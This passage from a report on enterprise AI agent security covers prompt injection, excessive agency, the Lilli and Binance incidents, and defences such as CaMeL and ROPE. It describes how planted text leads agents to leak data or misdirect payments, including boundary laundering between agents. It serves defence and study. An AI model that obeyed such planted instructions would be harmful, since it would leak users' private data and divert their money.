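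Companies can avoid much of this by pinning. Invariant Labs recommends checking a hash of each tool's description before the agent uses it, so that a changed description fails the check. For a self-contained skill, the hash can cover the whole package. The manufacturer's invoice-matching skill is probably short enough for someone to read in full. The company could then keep that copy on its list of approved components and refuse automatic updates. Pinning is weaker for a tool server that runs on its maker's machines, because the maker can change the code without changing any description, and the hashes will still match.

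## Weak configuration

Weak configuration here means a setting that makes an attack easier or more damaging, and that the operator could have chosen differently while still getting the work done. For example, the invoice assistant has a tool for sending email that it does not need. A malicious skill or a planted instruction could use that tool, and the manufacturer could have removed it without giving anything up.

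A software flaw needs a change to the code. EchoLeak relied on a filter that missed one way of writing a link, and only Microsoft could correct it. A model's tendency to follow planted text is a weakness of the model, and no setting or patch currently removes it. The manufacturer can delete the sending tool in minutes, but it has to wait for vendors to fix flaws in their software, and it has to plan around the model's weakness for as long as it uses the model.

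Unsafe defaults are harder to classify. Suppose a vendor ships an agent that schedules payments without asking anyone, and a customer never opens the settings page. The customer could have turned approvals on, so this is still weak configuration, even though the vendor may deserve most of the blame because it knows that many customers keep the defaults. If the product has no such setting, the fault lies in the design, and the customer can only decide whether to use it.

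The invoice assistant has to read suppliers' emails, so its access to the accounts mailbox is not a weakness in itself. But that access also lets it read last month's correspondence, which it rarely needs. Leaving the whole mailbox open is weak configuration if the mail service can limit access to one message at a time. If the service can only grant access to the whole mailbox, the wider access is unavoidable, and the manufacturer has to decide whether the assistant is useful enough to justify the risk.

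### Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant

A service that accepts requests from the internet without a login lets a stranger use it as if they were already inside the network. If the service is a model server, the stranger can run prompts at the company's expense. An open gateway or agent builder is worse because it can let them use the company's keys and connected systems.

In February 2026 an AI agent got into Lilli, the platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research and discuss client work. The agent belonged to CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent started with only a domain name and found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where programs send requests), 22 of which required no login.

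One of the 22 wrote users' searches to a database. Each request contained named fields and their values. McKinsey's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but their code pasted the field names straight into the database command. The database's error messages repeated those names, which showed the agent that its text was reaching the command. It made 15 attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until the database returned live data. Within two hours it could read and write to the whole production database.

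CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts in the database. The agent also found 95 sets of model settings there, including Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, and consultants would then have received altered advice from a tool they trusted. Databases can record every change to a table if the operator turns this on, so CodeWall's claim that such a change would leave no trace in the logs is too strong.

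CodeWall did not publish its exact requests, so outsiders cannot confirm the totals or every step, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. The message count is plausible, however. McKinsey has reported more than 500,000 prompts a month, and at that rate two years of prompts and answers would total at least 24 million messages.

McKinsey fixed the open endpoints within hours of learning about them. According to BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli*, the firm said an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. This is mostly consistent with CodeWall's account, since an agent can count the rows in a table without reading them. It is harder to reconcile with CodeWall's description of reading individual employees' search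 histories, which could easily mention clients. Neither McKinsey nor CodeWall claims that anyone changed a prompt.

The coding error was a software flaw, but the missing logins were weak configuration, as was storing the prompts where a search feature's database access could overwrite them. McKinsey built and ran Lilli, so it could have fixed any of these problems. Better settings would have helped even if the coding error had gone unnoticed. Requiring a login on every endpoint would have kept outsiders from reaching the error. Read-only access to the prompts would have stopped an intruder from altering Lilli's advice, though not from stealing data.

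### Flowise and late updates

An unpatched program combines a software flaw with a configuration choice. The vendor is responsible for the flaw, but once a fix is available, the operator decides when to install it.

Flowise is an open-source program for building chatbots and agents. Its component for connecting to MCP tool servers ran user-supplied JavaScript with the full rights of the Flowise server, so an attacker could run commands and read files there. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-59528, has the maximum severity score of 10. Flowise warned that an attacker needs only an API token, according to Particle.news' *Flowise CVSS 10 Flaw Now Exploited in the Wild*. Anyone who obtained one could take over the server and get any credentials its agents use.

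Flowise released the fix in September 2025. Operators had more than six months to install it before the security firm VulnCheck detected the first attempts to exploit the flaw, as SecurityWeek reported. All the traffic came from a single address on the Starlink satellite network, which suggests one attacker or a small group. These attempts alone do not show that any system was breached.

VulnCheck also counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers that anyone on the internet could reach. The figure is good evidence that many operators expose Flowise to the internet, but SecurityWeek notes that it is unclear how many of these servers run a vulnerable version, so the number an attacker could take over is unknown. Counts like this usually come from programs that contact large numbers of internet addresses and recognise software by its response. Such a scan can count one company's server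 several times, or include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It also misses servers inside company networks, which an intruder with one stolen login could still reach.

### More power than the task needs

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses the term "excessive agency" for giving an agent more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. The invoice assistant has more of all three than it needs.

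Each of these weaknesses helps an attacker in a different way. The unneeded mail tool allows a new kind of action, sending mail to a stranger. Access to every supplier's purchase records increases how much an attacker can steal. Scheduling payments without a clerk's confirmation removes the person who might have noticed a wrong amount.

**Shared accounts.** All the clerks use the assistant through one service account, so a junior clerk who is allowed to see only local suppliers could use it to look up all the others. So could anyone who steals that clerk's password. Separate accounts would limit the damage to what one user is allowed to see, but the OMNI-LEAK experiments showed that this doesn't help when the user who triggers the attack has full rights.

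**Readable keys.** Coding agents often work in folders whose configuration files contain passwords and tokens. An agent that can read such a file can also leak it, as Cursor did with the user's SSH key in Invariant Labs' experiment. The planted instruction stops working when the session ends, but the attacker can keep using a stolen key from another machine until someone revokes it.

**Unrestricted outbound connections** let an attacker send out what the agent has read. They also let malicious code in a package fetch further programs, as the code in the second LiteLLM release did every hour.

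**Automatic approval.** Many agents ask for approval before they run a command and offer a button to stop asking. A developer who presses it for a harmless command may also be approving later, harmful commands of the same type. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the scoring rules for a review of agents, gives an approval system at most one point out of three if a user can switch it off in a single step or permanently exempt a type of command.

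**Unknown AI tools.** An employee may connect a note-taking assistant to the company mailbox without telling the security team. Nobody then updates the assistant, and nobody revokes its token when the employee leaves. If the assistant's maker suffers a breach like the one at Salesloft, the company will not know to check whether it was affected.

Most of these settings are matters of degree. Adversa AI grades several of them from 0 to 4, where a higher grade means an attacker who controls the agent could do more damage.

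| Setting | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound network | Blocked except for listed addresses | Certain domains only | Unrestricted, with some protection for internal servers | Unrestricted, without that protection |
| Credentials | Sensitive values filtered out | Some credentials | API keys and tokens | SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser profiles |
| Independent action | Scheduled tasks, approval mandatory | Approval at certain points | Runs all day, approval optional | No approval possible |

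The manufacturer could grade the invoice assistant on this scale in an afternoon. If the agent can read the mail and finance tokens, its credentials would probably get a 3. The grade would be lower if only the host can read them, although malicious code in the host's packages could still steal them.

### What the AIRQ review measured

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) applied this scoring in June to 100 agents in ten product classes, from coding agents to workplace assistants. The review, known as AIRQ, found that only 11 per cent of the agents were both capable and well defended.

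| AIRQ's name for the group | Ways in for an attacker | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | Many | Strong | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Few | Strong | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Few | Weak | 16% |
| Exposed Giants | Many | Weak | 40% |

The 11 per cent excludes another third of the agents, which also had strong defences by AIRQ's standard but offered attackers fewer ways in. In all, 44 per cent had strong defences, although AIRQ's threshold for "strong" is generous, at only seven points out of 15.

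Adversa AI's AIRQ scored 100 agents' default settings from vendors' documents, published vulnerabilities and outside research. The project's web page, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that AIRQ is not a penetration test. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) carried the headline that only 11 per cent "survive a single hostile document", but nobody attacked the agents, with a hostile document or otherwise. Neelou and colleagues inferred the danger from finding that nearly all the agents could read private data, take in untrusted text and act on the outside world.

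Scoring agents from documents can make their defences look weaker or stronger than they are. An agent may score zero for good defences that its vendor never describes. But a vendor's technical documentation can earn two of the three points for each of five types of defence, or ten points in total, even if nobody has tested whether the defences work. The review found public evidence behind only 17 per cent of the points it awarded for defences. Some agents may therefore be in the "strong" groups because of good documentation.

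The defaults are also a poor guide to what a large company runs, so the published percentages are more useful as a survey of defaults than of corporate risk. AIRQ gives no credit for controls that come with an enterprise subscription or that the customer has to turn on. Neelou and colleagues found that the same product often scored very differently depending on which version they assessed, and they sensibly advise buyers to score each agent both as shipped and as configured.

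AIRQ also combines its three measurements into one number, for which higher is better:

$$\text{AIRQ} = B \times \frac{A \cdot D/7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

Here $A$ is the agent's exposure to attack, $B$ is the damage it could do once compromised, and $D$ is the strength of its defences. The score rises with $B$, so an agent that could do more damage gets a better score. Suppose two agents both have $A = 5$. One has perfect defences ($D = 15$) and could do little harm ($B = 2$), yet it scores 3.1, which Adversa AI labels "High Risk". The other scores 4.5, or "Medium Risk", although it has no defences and could do enormous harm ($B = 9$).

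Adversa AI intends the number to show how much capability a company can reasonably adopt, and it deliberately marks down agents that can do little. That may suit a buyer looking for a powerful agent, but the risk labels are misleading. The four groups do not depend on this formula, so the problem does not affect the 11 per cent.

One of the review's statistics is partly circular. The review reports that an agent's ability to run tools explains 76 per cent of the variation in potential damage. But half the weight in the damage score comes from code execution, file access and credentials, and the score for running tools covers much the same things. The two scores would therefore be strongly related whatever happened in real attacks.

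Adversa AI's press release *AIRQ* (2026) reports that vendors often ship protective controls switched off or charge extra for them. Of its findings, this one depends least on the scoring, and a customer can check it for any one product by opening the settings page. The press release calls the rating independent, but Adversa AI led the work and sells AI security, although contributors from other organisations reviewed it and the rules are public.

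### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what may be the largest theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. Binance published its initial report on 3 November, and the investigation was still under way.

The attack began in June. An engineer on Binance's wallet team was looking for a popular AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install software. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who his colleagues were.

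In September they approached another engineer through a recruitment site, posing as a company that did not exist. After several interviews they sent him a coding test that contained malware, and he ran it. The malware replaced one of his development tools with a version that ran the attackers' commands.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still moving money out nearly four hours after the first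 theft, while Binance tried to lock its systems.

Some coverage overstates AI's role. Constantin's article opens with the attackers using the tool to take control of the wallets, but according to its timeline, they used the tool to reach the developers' machines and then used stolen credentials to reach the wallets. Landymore's headline blames employees for "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). The June infection did start with a search for an AI tool, but an advertisement for any popular program could have had the same result. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

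The public accounts do not describe the internal tool, its permissions or what the attackers asked it to do. The attackers may have typed ordinary requests into it from the engineer's logged-in computer, and it may have had enough access to run commands on his colleagues' machines, which would be excessive agency. They may have used it only to find out where the developers kept their credentials. They could also have planted text that the developers' own AI tools later read, which would be prompt injection, but there is no public evidence of this. Each possibility would call for a different fix, so other companies cannot yet learn much from this step of the attack.

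Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he adds. Segal has a commercial interest in the threat of fake interviews, because his firm sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his list matches Binance's account. The deployment permission most clearly fits the definition of weak configuration, because Binance could have narrowed it.

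Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers seem not to have needed the keys, because they reached a service that was authorized to approve transactions and got it to approve theirs, much as the user at Tymshare got the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

### Are most AI incidents ordinary security failures?

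Many security professionals saw nothing new in Lilli's weaknesses. In The Stack, Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, described them as "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system". D'Angelo likewise argues that much of what people call AI security is still software security, data security and control over settings. He thinks people blame the model because it is the part they see.

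The criminal attacks described so far mostly support this. The thefts through LiteLLM, Drift and the fake Postmark server all relied on stolen credentials or ordinary malicious code. Cline is the main exception, and Amazon Q would have been another if the planted code had run.

These are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and they favour attacks that leave clear traces, which successful prompt injections often do not. We can fairly conclude that most known incidents are ordinary security failures, but nobody has the evidence to extend this to all incidents.

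The usual reply is that attackers get in by familiar routes, but AI makes the results worse. Rai also stressed the 95 writable system prompts, which would have let an attacker change how Lilli answered every employee. D'Angelo agrees that the AI increased the damage, but not that it provided the way in. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* makes a similar point about another exposure in early 2026, when a researcher named Fowler found databases that a company had left open. The mistake was familiar, but the company logged every interaction, so the databases held far more data than they otherwise would have, including audio that criminals could use to clone people's voices.

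Ordinary software can also turn one small change into widespread harm. Someone who can write to a payroll database can redirect everyone's salary, but employees soon notice when their pay doesn't arrive. A changed system prompt can affect answers on any subject, and it is harder to notice because a model's answers vary anyway. A consultant who gets a slightly worse recommendation has no reason to suspect tampering. This argument is convincing for Lilli but unproven for Binance, where the attackers had already fooled two engineers without the AI tool and might have reached the other two in the same way.

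Both sides would start by putting logins on open services, installing updates and removing unused permissions. They disagree about whether that is enough. If AI incidents are only ordinary failures, an existing security programme will cover them once it includes the new servers. If D'Angelo and Rai are right about the damage, the company must also protect its prompts and retrieval settings as carefully as its program code, by limiting who can change them and recording every change. Lilli's search feature could rewrite Lilli's instructions, a level of access that few companies would give a search feature to their source code.

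## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even with every service behind a login and every unnecessary permission removed, the invoice assistant's model will sometimes follow a planted instruction. The manufacturer can assume that the model will fail and enforce limits in ordinary software. For example, if a malicious email causes the model to request a payment of £50,000, a finance system that rejects anything over £5,000 will still block it.

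OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, offers a useful measure for judging such limits. It defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the invoice assistant, this is currently a scheduled payment of any size. If the assistant could only recommend payments, the maximum completed effect would be a bad recommendation. The guide advises companies to put each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls, so the payment limit belongs in the finance system rather than the system prompt.

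### Identities, sandboxes and outbound connections

The invoice assistant uses one service account for all the clerks. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and each task its own authority. When a clerk makes a request, the system issues a token that records the clerk, the agent and the permitted purpose. The host exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, such as reading one purchase record. The finance log can then show which clerk was responsible, and a thief who copies the credential has little time to use it. The host should also keep credentials out of the context window so that the model cannot leak them.

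A narrow credential still has to permit the task, and an attacker can misuse whatever it permits. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and the amount might both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI presents this as the agent's own mistake, but an attacker could cause the same payment by planting a reminder. Short-lived credentials still need to be revocable, because a token that an agent passed to another service may keep working after the agent is stopped.

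A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses code can reach. It suits agents that write and run their own code. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend one for an agent that analyses a company database with Python. If planted text makes the agent write destructive code, the damage stays inside the sandbox. But the agent has to return a table or chart to the user, and private data can leak through that output. A sandbox also does little to limit tools that are meant to act outside it, such as a payment tool. The isolation has to be complete to be effective. Cline's issue-sorting agent ran separately from the release job, but the two shared a cache, so they were not fully isolated.

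Letting an agent send data only to approved sites (egress control) would stop the simplest thefts, which put stolen text in the URL of an image on the attacker's server. It fails if an approved site can pass the data on, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak, or if the attacker can read the approved site, as in the Azure DevOps attack.

Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *IPI-proxy* that approved sites can also be the source of an attack, because an attacker can plant text in any wiki page, comment field or outside widget they can write to. Their free tool lets a company test its agent against such text without building fake websites. It sits between the agent and the internet and inserts one of 820 known attack texts into pages from sites the agent already visits. A separate server records whether the agent then tries to send data out.

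An attacker may even be able to buy an approved domain, like the expired one still on Agentforce's list in the 2025 ForcedLeak case. The check would have allowed data to go to the new owner because it compared only domain names, even though the approval was based on trust in the previous owner. Abandoned Hugging Face accounts cause the same problem for model downloads. Companies that use such lists need to check regularly who owns each domain and remove any that the agent no longer needs.

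### Asking a person first

A company can require a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders before the host runs the tool call. This works best when the person can tell a good request from a bad one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies files by running system commands. Its users would have to confirm many commands they do not understand, and an attacker could make a harmful one look innocent. Most people can judge a draft email more easily, but even a careful reader would miss stolen data encoded in invisible characters.

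The paper also warns against skipping approval for emails to colleagues, even though the data stays inside the company. An attacker could use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a transaction or ignore a security alert, and the message would come from a trusted account.

The more familiar problem is approval fatigue, in which people who confirm one correct request after another stop reading them. Suppose a clerk confirms 60 payments a day and one in 5,000 is fraudulent. The clerk would see a fraudulent one about every 83 working days, after approving thousands of legitimate ones. A company can reduce the problem by asking for confirmation only of unusual payments, such as those to a new account or for an amount that differs from the order.

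OpenAI advises that the approval window show the proposed effect, the record it will change and where any data will go, not just the name of a familiar tool. Cursor's window instead hid the part of the tool call that contained the user's SSH key. The manufacturer's window should take the invoice total and the agreed price directly from the email and the finance system, because if the model writes the summary, planted text can influence what the clerk sees.

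In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Its "Watch Mode" was supposed to keep users attentive on sensitive sites by pausing the agent whenever they looked at something else. Willison (2025) reports in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, that he tried this on GitHub and a banking site just after the launch, and the agent carried on when he switched to another application. This was one informal test of a new product, but it is a good reason to test an approval feature before relying on it.

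### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to decide which agents need approval. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

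"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as by making a payment. Including it makes the rule broader than Willison's three conditions for data theft, which would not have covered the inflated invoice. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised by a person or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the choices with hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the web and can access its customers' private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant browses and fills in forms freely, but in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent can change production systems, so it reads only material whose authors the company has checked. An agent can switch between these configurations during a session. For example, it could search the web and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens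 internal files, provided nothing can restore that ability.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", including the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state. He argued that an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems can change things only where little is at stake. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

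Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding which systems matter. An internal wiki may seem unimportant until another agent reads it and acts on its contents. Dividing work into sessions has a similar weakness. A new session starts with an empty context window, but a planted email is still in the mailbox and the agent still loads a false memory.

The harder objection to the rule is that many of the agents companies want have all three properties. The invoice assistant reads strangers' email, opens purchase records and schedules payments. Under the rule, it needs a person's approval, but a tired clerk may approve a payment without checking it. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that some popular uses, such as agents running in the background, will not fit the rule easily. The rule is best used to find agents that need a closer look.

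### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues argue for a stricter standard than supervision: once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard. Their six patterns therefore make an agent less flexible in exchange for a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement.

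| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that cannot be split up this way |
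| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | The planner's view of the text it is handling |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Any step that the program did not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model processes the results | Answers that depend on the exact request |

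The last pattern mainly protects against a user who plants text in their own request, such as a customer trying to get a discount from a sales chatbot. The others protect against outside content to different degrees.

A fixed plan prevents planted text from adding new actions, but not from changing the details of planned ones. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Planted text in a calendar entry cannot add a second email, but it can change the contents of the planned one. With more flexible tools, changing the details may be all an attacker needs. If the plan is to find some files and move them, planted text could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

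Map-reduce restricts the details as well. In the paper's example, an agent must collect this month's invoices from a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file wrongly included, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the quarantined model can return any kind of text because the planner never reads it. If the quarantined model finds an address in an email, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The planner can then use the label as the recipient of a message, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call. This protects the planner from planted commands, but those commands may still affect the content it passes along. If a user asks for a reply containing whatever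 information the sender wants, the quarantined model has to read the sender's email alongside the user's private ones. Planted text could make it include too much private information in the reply, which the planner would send without reading.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this by recording where every value came from. When they published it in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Willison wrote that it was an exception to the "alarmingly little progress" of the previous two and a half years.

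In CaMeL, a privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. The model writes a short Python program that sets out every step of the task, and a special interpreter runs it. When a line fetches an email, the interpreter stores the text in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives. When the program needs a fact from that text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.

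The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. If the program combines two values, the result inherits the labels of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against the company's policies. A policy might forbid the email tool from sending text derived from private data to anyone not entitled to read that data.

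CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. The first comes from the program, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls it control-flow integrity. It means the agent can only take steps that trusted information put into its plan. Untrusted data may still determine which planned branch the program follows, but it cannot add a branch. The second comes from the policies, which protect against data that corrupts a planned step, but only if someone has written suitable ones.

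CaMeL's privileged model plans from the tool descriptions, so it has to trust them. A malicious tool server could therefore plant instructions there that CaMeL would not treat as hostile. The design defends against outside text, so installed components need separate checks.

### What CaMeL stops, and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where an orchestrator divides work among specialised agents. They adapted AgentDojo's tasks for this and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They did not turn on any policies, so the results measure only the protection that comes from keeping the plan fixed.

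| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the fixed set without CaMeL, so the table is better evidence about how well CaMeL protects the weaker models. A new attack might well fool GPT-5.5, but it should not get past CaMeL's interpreter, because the privileged model never reads the attack.

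The few attacks that got through had a common cause, which the researchers call boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator got the details from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in its request to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction, which survived in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and planned to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

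A company that buys protected agents from different makers can undo each agent's protection by connecting them through ordinary text. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel, and the labels travel with the data.

The drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and grew by less than one point with multi-CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to add the output format to every tool's description. Stronger models seem to be better at planning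 without seeing the outputs.

Losses were much larger in other tests, including Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' simulated workplaces. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark that requires agents to change their plans as they work, which CaMeL forbids. The four models in that test were also older and weaker than GPT-5.5. The type of task probably matters more than any average, so a company would have to try CaMeL on its own work to know how much performance it would lose.

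CaMeL also takes more time and computing. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through the screen and tested it on 17 tasks. The models processed about 1.6 times as much input text as they did without a defence and produced about 35 times as much output. Some of the increase may come from repeated attempts, because the defended agent had up to five tries at each task. The extra model use cost $5.40, or roughly 32 cents a task. Fides, a rival defence that also tracks the flow of information, cost $76.07. CaMeL's extra cost would rarely matter for a job like checking an invoice, though the delay might.

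### ROPE: checking values without fixing the plan

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, lets the agent read outside text and change its plan. It checks only the calls that change something, and in those calls, it checks only the inputs an attacker could use to do harm, such as the recipient of a payment.

Before deployment, a language model lists these sensitive inputs and gives each a default rule, and people review the list. When a user makes a request, another model, the router, reads it and some trusted account details but no outside content, and can adjust the rules to suit the task. One rule accepts only values that appear in the request. Others also accept values from a source the user named, such as an email whose sender the mail system has verified, or from protected fields in the user's own records.

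Ordinary code then checks each call. If the agent wants to call tool $f_t$ at step $t$, every sensitive input $p$ must satisfy

$$x_{t,p} \in \mathrm{Adm}_t\big(\pi_r(f_t,p)\big)$$

Here $x_{t,p}$ is the value the agent tries to use, $\pi_r(f_t,p)$ is the rule for that input under the user's request $r$, and $\mathrm{Adm}_t$ is the set of values the rule accepts, given what the agent has read so far. The set grows as the agent reads trusted material, so the agent can use an address it finds halfway through a task. Text in an untrusted email never enters the set, however the attacker phrases it.

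On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded against ROPE 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the time across four models. When no attack was present, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7 per cent of tasks with ROPE and 46.7 per cent without a defence. With DRIFT, which completed the most tasks of the rival defences that kept attack success low, the figure was 18.3 per cent. Attacks revised to target ROPE were hardly more successful, whereas the same method raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent on one model. Three of ROPE's five authors also helped to create AgentDyn, so independent tests on other tasks would be valuable.

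Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded in the standard tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. For example, ROPE approved a message to Alice because the user had named her, but it could not assess the phishing link inside. In the other seven, the user had relied entirely on a source that an attacker could write to for a sensitive value.

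ROPE normally rejects such values, which can block legitimate tasks. In one test, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE could not distinguish it from an attacker's and blocked the payment.

The router can make mistakes too. As the router, Claude Opus 4.8 relaxed two default rules over the 60 AgentDyn tasks, but the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash relaxed 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8 per cent. A company can prevent the router from relaxing any defaults. This reduced the attack success rate to zero with every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed no more than 18.3 per cent of its tasks.

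### The invoice assistant under this design

Suppose the manufacturer rebuilds its assistant along CaMeL's lines. A clerk again asks it to check the packaging supplier's newest invoice and schedule payment if it is correct. The privileged model, which has not seen the email, writes a program with these steps:

1. Fetch the newest email from the packaging supplier.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number and the total.
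3. Look up the purchase record for that order.
4. If the supplier and the total match the record and the order is unpaid, schedule one payment. Otherwise, ask the clerk.

The quarantined model may try to follow the forged email's hidden request for last month's correspondence. But it has no tools and was not given the correspondence, so it can only return bad data, such as a strange order number or a wrong total. The program also has no step that sends email. Planted instructions to make a second payment also fail, because the program contains only one payment call and the email cannot add another.

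False data can cause harm even when an email contains no command. If the payment tool accepts a bank account number and the program copies that number from the invoice, an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could email an invoice with a genuine order number, the correct total and their own account number. The quarantined model would extract the number correctly, the program would run as planned, and the money would go to the attacker.

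To stop this, the manufacturer needs a policy that accepts account numbers only from its own supplier records. Its finance system already does this by paying only accounts on file, and ROPE could apply a similar rule to the payee. Both protections depend on the records being correct. If the assistant could also update bank details from emails, the attacker would send a notice of a new account first and the invoice a week later. Changes to bank details should therefore go to an employee, who can call the supplier on a number the company already has.

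Ordinary code should separately check the total by comparing it with the purchase record. If the program instead asked the quarantined model whether the invoice looked correct, planted text could make the model answer "yes", but such text can't affect a comparison of two numbers. Checking that the order is unpaid stops a dishonest supplier from billing twice for one delivery.

Drafting replies needs another policy. To answer a question about a price, the quarantined model may need both the supplier's email and the purchase record, and planted text could make it include more of the record than the question requires. The manufacturer could allow text derived from a purchase record to be sent only to that supplier's address on file. Someone impersonating the supplier would then receive nothing, though the supplier might still learn something it should not.

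### Whether such agents are worth deploying

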